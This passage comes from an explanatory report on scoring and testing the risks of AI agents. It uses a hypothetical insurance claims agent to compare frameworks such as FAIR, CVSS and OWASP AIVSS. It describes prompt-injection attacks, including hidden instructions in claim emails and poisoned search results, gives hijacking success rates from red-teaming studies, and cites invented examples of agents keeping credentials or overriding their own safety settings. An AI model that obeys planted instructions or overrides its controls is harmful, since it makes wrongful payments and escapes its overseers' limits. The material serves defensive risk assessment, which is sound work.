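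Each factor scores 1, 2 or 3, so the result runs from 1 to 81. The claims agent might score 2 on every factor, which gives 16, because staff could process claims if it failed and its powers are limited. But the Cloud Security Alliance advises a higher criticality score for systems that control payments, which would raise the result to 24. An assessor who also gave permission a 3, because the agent writes to a live payment system, would get 36, so one-point disagreements on two factors can more than double the result.

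Unlike ARC, this method gives a system a lower score for having controls. If a handler released every payment, autonomy could drop from 2 to 1, which would halve the score. But one low factor can hide high ones. A system that scores the maximum of 3 on three factors and 1 on autonomy gets 27, barely more than the 24 for a system with three 2s and a 3. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore tells assessors to keep the four separate scores as well as the product.

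Its worked example contains a mistake. An agent that can change access policies in a live system scores 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, but the printed result is 48. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview of the method, repeats the figure. No four scores from 1 to 3 can multiply to 48. The document also refers to a five-point scale, so the 48 may be left over from an earlier version.

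The published web text describes the low, medium and high tiers in words but does not say which scores fall in each. A customer-service bot that issues refunds by preset rules is medium risk because the company can correct its mistakes, and the claims agent would probably be medium risk too. The tier determines how many of the alliance's more than 240 controls apply. In one illustration, a medium-risk system gets 150 and a high-risk system gets all of them. An agent in ARC's highest tier can therefore be in the middle tier here, and neither instrument has loss data that would show which rating is right.

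### Scoring each risk separately

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has an Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which also shortens to ARC. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) start from what an agent can do, such as searching the web, running code or carrying out business transactions. Each capability brings certain risks, as do the agent's components and the design of the system around it. GovTech's *Interactive Risk Register* lists 46 risks and 88 controls.

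The assessor scores each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and keeps those that meet a minimum score on both. A hypothetical web-research agent has 38 applicable risks. With minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, ten remain, and the developers need 17 controls. A hypothetical agent that builds web apps has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 remain. More remain partly because this agent can do more and partly because its owner chose a lower minimum for likelihood.

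The framework from Khoo and colleagues produces a list of controls to implement, which is more useful to an engineer than a tier. Some controls are mandatory, some are standard but adaptable, and others are for high-risk systems. For business transactions, one standard control lets the agent only propose a payment, which a separate controller then executes. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

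GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* assigns dollar losses to the impact scale. A loss below $10,000 scores 2, one up to $100,000 scores 3, one up to $1 million scores 4, and anything larger scores 5. It suggests that finance firms keep every risk that scores at least 4 on impact, however unlikely, and every risk that scores at least 3 on both impact and likelihood. GovTech's *For AI Developers* instead multiplies the two scores and keeps risks with a product above 9. Both rules keep the same six risks in its example of a fact-checking agent.

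They do not agree on the claims agent. Suppose it handles 20,000 small claims a year and wrongly pays 1% of them, at €300 each. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance each year of an attack that makes it pay 2,000 false claims at €450. Treating euros as dollars, the scores come out like this:

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | At least 3 on both | Finance rule | Product above 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
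| Wrong payments, counted singly (€300) | 2 | 5 | Drop | Drop | Keep (10) |
| Wrong payments, counted by year (€60,000) | 3 | 5 | Keep | Keep | Keep (15) |
| Attack (€900,000) | 4 | 2 | Drop | Keep | Drop (8) |

The scale does not specify whether a loss is per event or per year, so whether the wrong payments count under the first two rules depends on which the assessor chooses. Assessors could also disagree about the attack's likelihood. A 5% chance fits the description of level 2, "unlikely but possible", but level 5 covers attacks that need only basic access, and anyone can email a claim.

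### What is wrong with risk matrices

Practitioners have complained about such scales for years. A risk matrix, or heat map, plots likelihood against impact and colours the worst corner red. ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom* reports that the telecoms company's security team found several fundamental flaws in its own matrix. The ratings were open to bias, nobody could say exactly what "red" or "high" meant, and people often gave scores without having defined what they were measuring. The case study promotes a rival method, but its criticism about definitions also applies to the claims agent's table.

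Another objection to multiplying these scores is that they are ordinal, so they rank levels without measuring how far apart they are. On GovTech's scale, a level 5 loss is at least a hundred times as large as a level 2 loss, but multiplication treats it as two and a half times as bad. Losses of $110,000 and $990,000 both score 4. The product therefore understates rare, very large losses, which are the ones most likely to threaten a firm.

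Tiers still work well enough for deciding who must approve an agent and which minimum controls it needs, and a firm has duties over regulated data whatever its expected losses. Tiers are much less suitable for deciding whether a particular control is worth its cost.

### Expected loss

For that decision, an assessor can use Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method from cybersecurity. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". In its simplest form, the calculation is:

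Expected yearly loss = loss events per year × average loss per event

The claims agent's routine errors lead to wrong payments on 1% of 20,000 claims, or 200 payments. At €300 each, they cost €60,000 a year. The attack would involve 2,000 false claims at €450 each, for a total loss of €900,000. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is €45,000.

By expected loss, the routine errors are the bigger problem, but the insurer will lose close to €60,000 to them every year and can budget for it. The attack has an expected loss of €45,000 a year, but the insurer will lose nothing to it in most years and €900,000 in a bad one. If the yearly chance stays at 5%, the probability of at least one such attack within ten years is about 40%. The expected loss helps to compare controls, while the €900,000 matters for reserves or insurance.

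An assessor who cannot estimate the frequency directly can multiply how often someone tries to cause harm by the probability that an attempt succeeds. One serious attempt every two years, with a 10% chance of success, gives the 5%. The frequency of attempts depends on what attackers expect to gain, how much effort they need and what they risk. Raising the claims agent's limit to €5,000 could therefore make attacks more frequent as well as more expensive, a change that might not affect ARC's scores at all.

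The size of a loss also has two parts. The primary loss is the money paid out plus the cost of responding. Secondary losses come from how others react, such as a regulator's fine or customers leaving, and only some incidents cause them. The €900,000 estimate excludes secondary losses, so it is low.

Real inputs are uncertain, so analysts use ranges. If the error rate is between 0.5% and 2%, routine errors would cost between €30,000 and €120,000 a year. With several uncertain inputs, analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often losses of each size occur, so the insurer can estimate the chance of losing more than, say, €500,000 in a year.

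The method can also be used to judge whether the handler's approval, which left the ARC tier unchanged, is worth its cost. Checking 20,000 payments for five minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, which costs roughly €67,000 at €40 an hour. The two risks together have an expected cost of €105,000, so the checks pay for themselves if handlers prevent at least 64% of those losses. That is doubtful if handlers start approving by reflex.

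A daily limit on total payments may be better value. Small claims averaging €300 would come to about €16,000 a day, so a €50,000 limit leaves room for busy days. If staff stop the agent when it reaches the limit, an attack can cost at most about €50,000 instead of €900,000, and its expected cost falls from €45,000 to €2,500. The limit does almost nothing to reduce routine errors, which need better checks of each claim.

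### Finding the frequencies

All these results depend on frequencies that may be little more than guesses. According to Risk.net's *Modelling cyber risk*, banks' risk managers find cyber losses especially hard to model because some attacks happen daily while the most damaging are still uncommon. Critics of FAIR say its results remain guesswork. Frequencies are even harder to estimate for agents, because they have a short history, their models change and few firms publish their failures.

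The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* shows how easily weak inputs can produce an impressive figure. It describes an agent that scans 500 vendors a day and emails them about security problems. It assumes an error rate of 0.5% and calculates 2.5 bad emails a week, but the correct figure is 2.5 a day. It puts legal costs and settlements at $50,000 to $250,000 per incident and the yearly loss at $6 million to $12 million. With the arithmetic corrected and scans every day, the loss would exceed $45 million even at the lowest cost per incident. The post gives no data for the error rate or for the assumption that every bad email leads to legal costs, yet it claims a nearly 150-fold return on $80,000 of controls.

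The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, which sets out how to carry out a FAIR analysis, warns against this kind of false precision. An estimate is accurate if the true value falls within its range, and a narrow range built on poor data will often miss it. A range can also be too wide to help, as when someone building a hangar is told only that an aircraft's wingspan is between 10 and 300 feet. The Open Group considers an estimate precise enough when more precision would not change the decision.

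The insurer can measure its routine errors well enough in a pilot. If handlers checked 1,500 claims and found 15 wrong payments, the true error rate would probably lie between about 0.6% and 1.6%, so these errors would cost roughly €36,000 to €96,000 a year. The insurer would learn almost nothing about a rare attack from the same pilot, because it should expect to see none in four weeks whether the yearly chance is 1% or 10%.

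For the attack, it is easier to work backwards from the decision. If the daily limit costs €5,000 a year in staff time and saves €850,000 when an attack happens, it pays for itself as long as the yearly chance of an attack is above 0.6%, or about once in 170 years. The insurer only has to judge whether an attack is likelier than that, not whether the true figure is 2% or 10%. For an agent that pays strangers based on their emails, it very probably is.

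## Scoring a security flaw in an agent

Tiers and expected losses apply to a whole deployment, but security teams also have to rank individual flaws because they usually find more than they can fix at once. Suppose a tester hides an instruction in white text in a claim email, and the claims agent follows it and pays a claim it should have refused. The insurer's security team must decide whether to fix this flaw before the others. For ordinary software, teams usually start from a severity score between 0 and 10, and OWASP has extended that score to cover agents.

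### The usual score for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) belongs to FIRST, a US-based non-profit that helps computer security incident teams. The current version, 4.0, was released on 1 November 2023, according to the US government's vulnerability database, NVD.

An assessor scores a flaw by answering eleven questions, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists with their possible answers. Five are about how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, whether it needs special conditions, what privileges the attacker must already have, and whether a user has to do anything. For the other six, the assessor rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, first for the flawed system and then for systems beyond it.

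FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* calls these the "vulnerable system" and the "subsequent system", and the second can include human safety. In the claim email attack, the agent is the vulnerable system and the payment system is a subsequent one. OWASP tells assessors to consider every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools or through other agents. At PocketOS, that would have been everything the token gave access to.

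The eleven answers can combine in 104,976 ways, far too many for experts to score individually. OWASP explains in version 0.5 of its own scoring system that, for CVSS, experts scored groups of similar combinations instead. The calculator looks up the group's score and subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst case in the group. A result from 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 or more is Critical.

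FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that the CVSS base score measures severity and warns against using it alone to assess risk. Further questions adjust the score for what attackers are doing and for the organisation's environment. However, NVD publishes only base scores, so each organisation has to answer those questions itself. None of the eleven base questions covers how much the flawed software can do on its own.

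### Ten risks and ten factors

OWASP's AIVSS takes the CVSS 4.0 base score and adds points for features of the agent. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, still treated it as the current version in July.

OWASP argues for adding points when a flaw is in an agent, using the example of a common flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database. The flaw is dangerous even in a passive reporting tool, but it could be much worse in an agent, which might read the data, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor without further help.

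OWASP sorts the security risks of agents into ten categories and scores one invented example of each:

| Core risk | OWASP's example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Planted instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | An agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | A crafted message to one agent disrupts others | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
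| Orchestration exploitation | An attacker takes over the agent that directs the others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | A deepfaked identity helps to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Memory and context manipulation | An employee poisons the database a PR agent relies on | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | False readings make a water-treatment agent cut off a city | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
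| Supply chain risk | A compromised software library takes over the host computer | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | Faulty logs make an incident impossible to reconstruct | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | An attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The factor sum is the total of the agent's scores on ten features, which OWASP calls amplification factors. The assessor scores each feature 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column shows the claims agent's scores.

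| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful access | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain language for looking things up | Plain language drives its actions | 1 |
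| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Decides from broad signals | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Some variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace its reasons | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Session memory | Long-term memory | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on roles as it works | 0 |
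| Multi-agent | Works alone | One or two known agents | Complex networks of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | Its own prompts or settings | Its own tools, control flow or code | 0 |

The claims agent's factor sum is 4.5. All ten factors have the same weight, so the ability to read plain language adds as much to an agent's sum as the ability to rewrite its own code.

### From factors to a score

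The assessor first calculates how many points the agent's features add:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The first term is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10, and the factor sum determines how much of that gap the uplift fills. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. OWASP uses 0.97 by default, reasoning that attacks on agents are often just written text, so an attacker can turn a published example into a real attack with little effort.

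The assessor then adjusts for controls:

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. The result uses the same bands as CVSS, from Low to Critical.

In OWASP's tool-misuse example, an attacker instructs an internet-facing agent that can generate and run code, and the agent infects internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4, which is 0.6 points below the maximum of 10. The factor sum is 9.0, so the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.52. With no mitigation, the total is 9.92, which rounds to 9.9.

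Version 0.5 instead averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied the average by the threat multiplier. The tool-misuse flaw, which then had a factor sum of 8.5, scored 8.7, lower than its CVSS score. The compromised library dropped from 9.3 to 5.0 because OWASP gave it a factor sum of 1.0. A flaw that lets an attacker take over the host computer was therefore rated medium because the agent's special abilities played little part in the attack. Version 0.8 avoids this by treating the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor" and only adding to it before applying the mitigation factor.

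### A planted instruction in a claim email

Suppose the hidden line in the claim email has a CVSS score of 6.0. Ways of manipulating agents through email are public knowledge, so the threat multiplier is 0.97. The uplift is 4.0 × 0.45 × 0.97, or 1.75, and the AIVSS score is 7.7. The table shows what happens if the insurer changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Factor sum | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
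| None | 4.5 | 7.7 | High |
| Full logs (opacity 0) | 4.0 | 7.6 | High |
| A handler approves every action (autonomy 0) | 3.5 | 7.4 | High |
| Two agents share the work (multi-agent 0.5) | 5.0 | 7.9 | High |
| The assessor knows of no exploit (threat multiplier 0.50) | 4.5 | 6.9 | Medium |
| The assessor declares partial mitigation | 4.5 | 6.4 | Medium |
| The assessor declares strong mitigation | 4.5 | 5.2 | Medium |

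Removing all of the agent's autonomy lowers the score by 0.3 or 0.4 points, depending on rounding, while declaring strong mitigation lowers it by 2.5. Even if the insurer could remove all ten features, the score would only fall to the original CVSS score of 6.0, so the assessor's opinion of the controls affects the score more than the agent's entire design. Westcott's worked example shows the same imbalance. It has the same CVSS score and a much higher factor sum of 7.0, but it scores 7.2, less than the claims agent, because it assumes partial mitigation.

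The effect is larger for severe flaws. With strong mitigation, OWASP's tool-misuse flaw drops from 9.9 to 6.6, nearly three points below the CVSS score that was meant to be its floor. No flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, so all of them are rated Medium or Low. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3, which rules out Critical. The agent's design makes little difference to a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4, which would score 9.4 in an agent with none of the ten features and 10.0 in an agent with all of them.

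CVSS base scores ignore an organisation's own defences, so a score that accounts for good controls can reasonably be lower. OWASP counts mitigation as strong only if the controls are validated and consistently enforceable under real conditions, and it tells assessors to assume weak mitigation unless they can show otherwise. But it has no data to support the size of the reduction. It describes 0.67 as a provisional value that the framework's designers agreed on and intend to adjust once organisations report how well their mitigations work.

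The formula also does not specify where to count a control. If a handler approves every payment, the assessor could set autonomy to 0, which gives a score of 7.4, or treat the approval as a strong mitigation, which gives 5.2. Doing both gives 4.9. OWASP does not prohibit counting the control twice, and a team that wants its agent released has a reason to do so.

The insurer can deal with both problems by recording two scores, 7.7 without the mitigation factor for inherent risk and the lower score with it for residual risk. OWASP makes recording the inputs optional, but without them a manager who sees a 5.2 can't tell whether the flaw is minor or the score is low because someone vouched for the controls. That matters more when a release committee uses the scores to classify the agent.

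### What the extra points change

The uplift barely changes the order of OWASP's own ten examples, although OWASP writes that it can significantly reshuffle the order in which a team fixes its flaws. Cascading failures overtake identity impersonation and a tie at the top breaks, but the order is otherwise the same as under CVSS. If an insurer finds several flaws in one agent and gives them the same factor scores, threat multiplier and mitigation factor, the uplift cannot change their order, apart from ties created by rounding. It can change the order of flaws in different agents, or of flaws that exploit different features of the same agent.

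The uplift pushes scores together. Under CVSS, one of OWASP's ten example flaws is Low, three are Medium, three are High and three are Critical. Under AIVSS, three are High and seven are Critical. OWASP advises treating all scores within a band as equivalent, so a team following that advice would have seven equal top priorities and need another way to choose among them.

Low scores rise the most because they have the most room to increase. In OWASP's example of an attacker slowly shifting an assistant's goal, the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP attributes the danger to how the agent is set up, so it recommends that the deployer restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory rather than concentrate on the technical flaw. Better design lowers the score more for such flaws. Each full factor removed from that assistant lowers its score by almost 0.8 points, compared with about 0.06 for the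 tool-misuse agent.

Because of the same feature, a flaw with a CVSS score of zero, meaning no technical impact, would still score 4.4 with a factor sum of 4.5. No unmitigated flaw in the claims agent could therefore be rated Low at the default threat multiplier. When a flaw has little technical impact, its score mostly reflects the agent, which the insurer has already rated by other means.

OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, like those in a risk matrix, so teams should not average them across flaws or treat a 9.7 as more urgent than a 9.4. But it does treat 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningfully different, because they fall in different bands. That is hard to defend when a half-point disagreement on one factor can move a flaw from one band to another.

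Practitioners' views don't match the scores very well either. In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to rank the ten core risks by severity. They put access control violation first, followed closely by critical systems interaction and goal manipulation. Goal manipulation has the lowest score among OWASP's examples. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the contributors ranked broad categories and each score describes one scenario. But OWASP presents the survey as an external check on the framework, even though the respondents had contributed to it.

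### Whether two assessors would agree

Two people who use CVSS to score the same flaw should get similar results. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) examined how evaluators rate common and serious types of flaw. In its sample, 85% of evaluators considered CVSS inconsistent, although 80% still found it useful. The study predates the release of version 4.0, whose new questions may have removed some disagreements and created others.

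Inconsistent CVSS scores also make AIVSS scores inconsistent, but less so. If one assessor gives the claim email flaw a CVSS score of 5.0 and another gives it 7.0, their AIVSS scores are 7.2 and 8.3, which reduces the gap from two points to about one. AIVSS also requires eleven more judgements, on the ten factors and the mitigation. Changing the mitigation rating alone from weak to partial lowers the score from 7.7 to 6.4.

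OWASP's own scoring suggests that the factors are difficult to apply consistently, even for experts on the same project. Version 0.5 gives the compromised library a factor sum of 1.0 because the agent is simply the victim of a conventional software attack. Version 0.8 describes essentially the same attack and again calls the agent the victim, but gives a factor sum of 6.5. The more detailed rubric in version 0.8 may explain part of the difference.

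Version 0.8 also contains discrepancies. The agent in the tool-misuse example can update configurations, and OWASP scores its self-modification at 0.5, following the rubric. The water-treatment agent overrides its own safety configuration and gets a 1. An assessor could justify the higher score by arguing that overriding a safety setting changes the agent's control flow, but another assessor might easily disagree.

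### Use on real flaws

No published trial appears to have tested AIVSS on real findings. OWASP mentions organisations that have used it over several rounds of assessment but gives no results. Nobody has shown that flaws with higher AIVSS scores lead to more incidents or larger losses, or that teams make better decisions with AIVSS than with CVSS.

Westcott, head of threat research at the security company Spektion, says his company does not use it because scoring an agent takes expertise in AI security and detailed knowledge of the system. He expects only the developers of AI products to manage the scoring. Yet the deployer, not the developer, knows and controls how much autonomy and access the agent has. A home insurer that bought its claims agent, for example, would know these details but would probably lack the expertise to score the agent.

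He also doubts that anyone could keep the scores up to date. He counted 555 stable releases of OpenAI's coding agent Codex between January and mid-July 2026, compared with 25 of the Firefox browser. If 3% of the Codex releases changed something important, a team would have had to rescore a single flaw more than 15 times in that period. The 3% is an assumption, and coding tools change unusually fast. Spektion also sells an alternative to this kind of scoring, software that watches how programs behave while they run.

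AIVSS needs a CVSS score, which an assessor can calculate for any flaw, as OWASP did for ten invented ones. His objection that it needs a published CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, therefore goes too far. But nobody will publish a CVE for a weakness in one insurer's claims agent, so the insurer has to do all the scoring itself.

### A decision tree instead of a number

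OWASP is working on a companion to AIVSS that uses a decision tree. It follows the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization method, in which the answers to a few questions lead directly to a deadline. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, has a draft tree in its *AIVSS*. The draft is unfinished and its introduction is still a placeholder, but its table of outcomes is complete.

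The assessor makes three choices:

- Exploitation: none, a public example or well-known method, or active attacks.
- The agent's role: a "copilot" that needs human oversight, a "specialist" with autonomy in one field, or a "prime mover" with broad autonomy.
- Impact: contained, significant (a major business function or a moderate financial loss), or critical (a threat to the whole organisation or to public safety).

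Each of the 27 combinations leads to one of four outcomes: deferring the fix (one combination), including it in scheduled maintenance (seven), making it outside the normal schedule (eleven), or acting immediately (eight).

For the claim email, the method of attack is well known, the claims agent is a specialist, and the impact is arguably significant, so the tree's outcome is a fix outside the normal schedule. If handlers approved every action, the agent would count as a copilot and the fix could wait for scheduled maintenance. In AIVSS, the flaw stays High even when the agent's autonomy is removed. The tree has no separate entry for mitigation, so an assessor cannot lower the urgency just by declaring the controls strong.

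The three choices still require judgement. If the assessor rated the impact as contained, the fix could wait for scheduled maintenance even without the handlers. That rating would be reasonable for a single false payment of €450, but not for a mass attack in which the insurer could lose €900,000.

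## Testing an agent before release

Every rating depends on assumptions about what the agent will do. The insurer's loss estimate assumes that the claims agent wrongly pays 1% of small claims, and a low AIVSS score may assume that a control works under attack. Tests can replace some of these assumptions with measurements if the test conditions are close enough to those of the job.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

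An agent can handle a claim correctly and get the same claim wrong an hour later. If it succeeds on 95% of tasks, and each result is independent of the others, it has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of getting ten in a row right. To get ten in a row right 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% per task.

A test result means little unless the testers state how they counted repeated tries. An agent that succeeds in 95% of tries will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten. One success is enough for a coding agent if a program can pick out the version that works. But an insurer that pays claims based on an agent's first answer needs to know how likely the agent is to be right every time.

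The 60% figure also depends on errors occurring at random. If the agent always failed on the same difficult 5% of claims and never on the rest, the insurer could learn to recognise those claims and send them to staff. Testers can tell the two patterns apart by running the agent on the same claims several times.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated trials with reworded tasks and faulty tools. The rewordings swap synonyms, change date formats or add distractions, much as real claimants would. But its experiments ran each configuration only twice, and a failure that occurs in one run out of twenty has only about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in two runs.

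### Attacking one component at a time

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) comes from the chip company NVIDIA and the security company Lakera. It treats a system's risk as the combined effect of risks in its parts, such as the model, tools, memory and data sources. A fault can grow or fade as it passes from one part to the next, so adding the parts' separate risk scores would not give the system's risk.

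Ghosh and colleagues use AI agents to find a system's weak points. In a sandbox, an attacker agent inserts hostile material and an evaluator agent measures the effects. A defender agent then guards the weak points they find. The design also includes an agent that oversees the whole workflow and plans attacks across it, but this agent is left for future work.

Each test specifies where the attack goes in, what it should achieve, where to look for its effects and how to score them from 0 to 1. Testers can insert the attack between any two components. A poisoned document normally has to turn up in a search before it can affect the agent, so if the attack fails, testers cannot tell whether the model resisted the document or never saw it. They therefore place the text directly in the search results. For the claims agent, they could hide an instruction in the policy record that a lookup returns.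 The score measures the effect of an attack that reaches that point, but not how often attacks would reach it.

Ghosh and colleagues tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web and writes reports. They ran 21 attacks in each of 22 scenarios, repeated each attack five times for a total of 2,310 runs, and scored every run at three stages of the work. The average risk score of attacks hidden in retrieved material fell from 0.38 at the first stage to 0.17 in the final report, so the later stages gave some protection against them. The average score for harmful requests typed in by the user rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44.

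The averages don't show that at least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. For a few scenarios, the testers added an instruction to leave out unrelated links and text. This roughly halved the average risk, but each of those attacks still fully succeeded at least once. In a separate experiment with 2,200 requests for harmful content, prompt rules and a small guard model cut the success rate from 24.0% to 3.7%.

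The scores are approximate. A language model judged most of the results, and when people checked 99 of its scores, they agreed exactly with 76.8%. The case study is also weak evidence about agents that can pay people, because AI-Q follows fixed steps and its tools can only read data. The first experiment did not measure whether the added instruction made the reports less useful. The insurer has to test ordinary claims as well, because a claims agent that refused every claim would pass any test of this kind.

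### Attacks written for the agent

Testing an agent with ready-made attacks can make it look safer than it is. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, measured this effect in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. "Hijacking" is its term for a form of prompt injection. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built at ETH Zurich, to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent received a legitimate task, came across data containing an attack, and counted as hijacked if it carried out the attacker's task.

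The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model, then tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the simulated travel, Slack and banking settings, so a real attacker might not need to know the insurer's systems in detail.

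CAISI also repeated attacks across five attacker tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one try and 80% after 25. Some tasks must have had a success rate well below 57% per try, because 25 independent tries at 57% would almost always succeed at least once. This supports CAISI's advice to report each task separately.

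Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Edelman, Rando and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include all the participants' failed attempts, so they are not comparable with the 81% for one strong attack.

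CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked every model at least once and that more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round, so an insurer with a cheaper model should try attacks that have beaten more robust ones. It also needs recent attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, with scenarios that include unintended payments.

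These results make the insurer's loss estimate look too low. The insurer assumed one serious attempt every two years, with a 10% chance of success. But a fraudster would send more than one email. At a 0.5% success rate per email, 100 different emails would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one success, if the tries were independent. Once an email worked, the fraudster could reuse it. The yearly chance of a successful attack would rise from 5% to about 20%, and the expected loss from €45,000 to nearly €180,000. These figures are not a forecast, because the competition's scenarios differ from the claims mailbox, but they are a good reason to measure the success rate for the mailbox itself.

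### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the insurer splits the job between two agents. One reads each claim and passes the amount to the other, which pays it. The first writes "1.200", meaning €1,200, but the second reads it as €1.20 and pays that instead of sending the claim to a handler. Both agents could have passed their own tests, because each used numbers consistently.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that deployers test the agents in a multi-agent system together. An agent's behaviour depends on earlier messages and events, so some failures appear only after several rounds of interaction, and single-question tests cannot reproduce them. The paper recommends four stages: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated sandbox, a limited pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. If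 the results of one stage contradict those of the previous stage, testers should find out why before continuing.

In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues advise starting sandbox tests with few agents and few possible actions, then adding more as confidence in the controls grows. The agents need the same prompts and tools they will have in production, since even a small change in wording can alter how a group behaves. The amount of testing grows quickly because each extra agent multiplies the possible situations, and testers have to run each one several times.

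Rare failures may never occur during testing unless testers cause them. Testers can corrupt a message between agents, a search result or a stored memory, or make a tool or outside service fail. They observe whether the system contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse. In an example from the 2025 report, testers give a forecasting agent one misread order figure and add up the cost of the materials, overtime and transport that other agents order as a result.

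Tools that visibly fail seem to cause agents fewer problems than tools that return bad data. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered the replies that tools gave to five agent configurations. The agents passed about 92% of both the security tests and the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of the tests in which a tool returned bad data. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, and stronger ones may do better. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) separately tests replies that are wrong but plausible, because they raise no error for software to catch.

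Messages between agents can also fail unnoticed. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected communication faults in a study of more than 29,000 runs. About 21% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign, and the share rose to 76% when part of a message was missing. Changing the workflow's structure rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, mainly because later agents could get the missing evidence another way, while changing the model rescued less than 5%. An insurer that finds such failures should review which agents can check which information before it pays for a better model.

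### What a valid test measures

A test is valid if it measures what the deployer cares about and supports the decision that follows. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues distinguishes five kinds of validity, which apply to a single agent too:

| Validity | Question | How the claims agent's tests could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tests cover the relevant cases? | They include burst pipes but no storm damage |
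| Criterion | Do the results predict real outcomes? | Versions with better scores make just as many wrong payments in the pilot |
| Construct | Does the measurement capture what matters? | Testers score how helpful the emails sound, not whether the payments are right |
| External | Do the results carry over to other settings? | Test emails are tidy, while real ones contain blurred photographs |
| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a wrong result? | Managers remove the handlers' checks after a misleadingly clean test |

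Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for unrealistic simulations. If the claims agent wrongly paid 1% of simulated claims and the insurer chose a factor of 2, it would plan for 2%. The factor is a matter of judgement, and it doesn't help with failures too rare to appear in testing, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. If 300 different attacks all failed, the true success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as about 1%.

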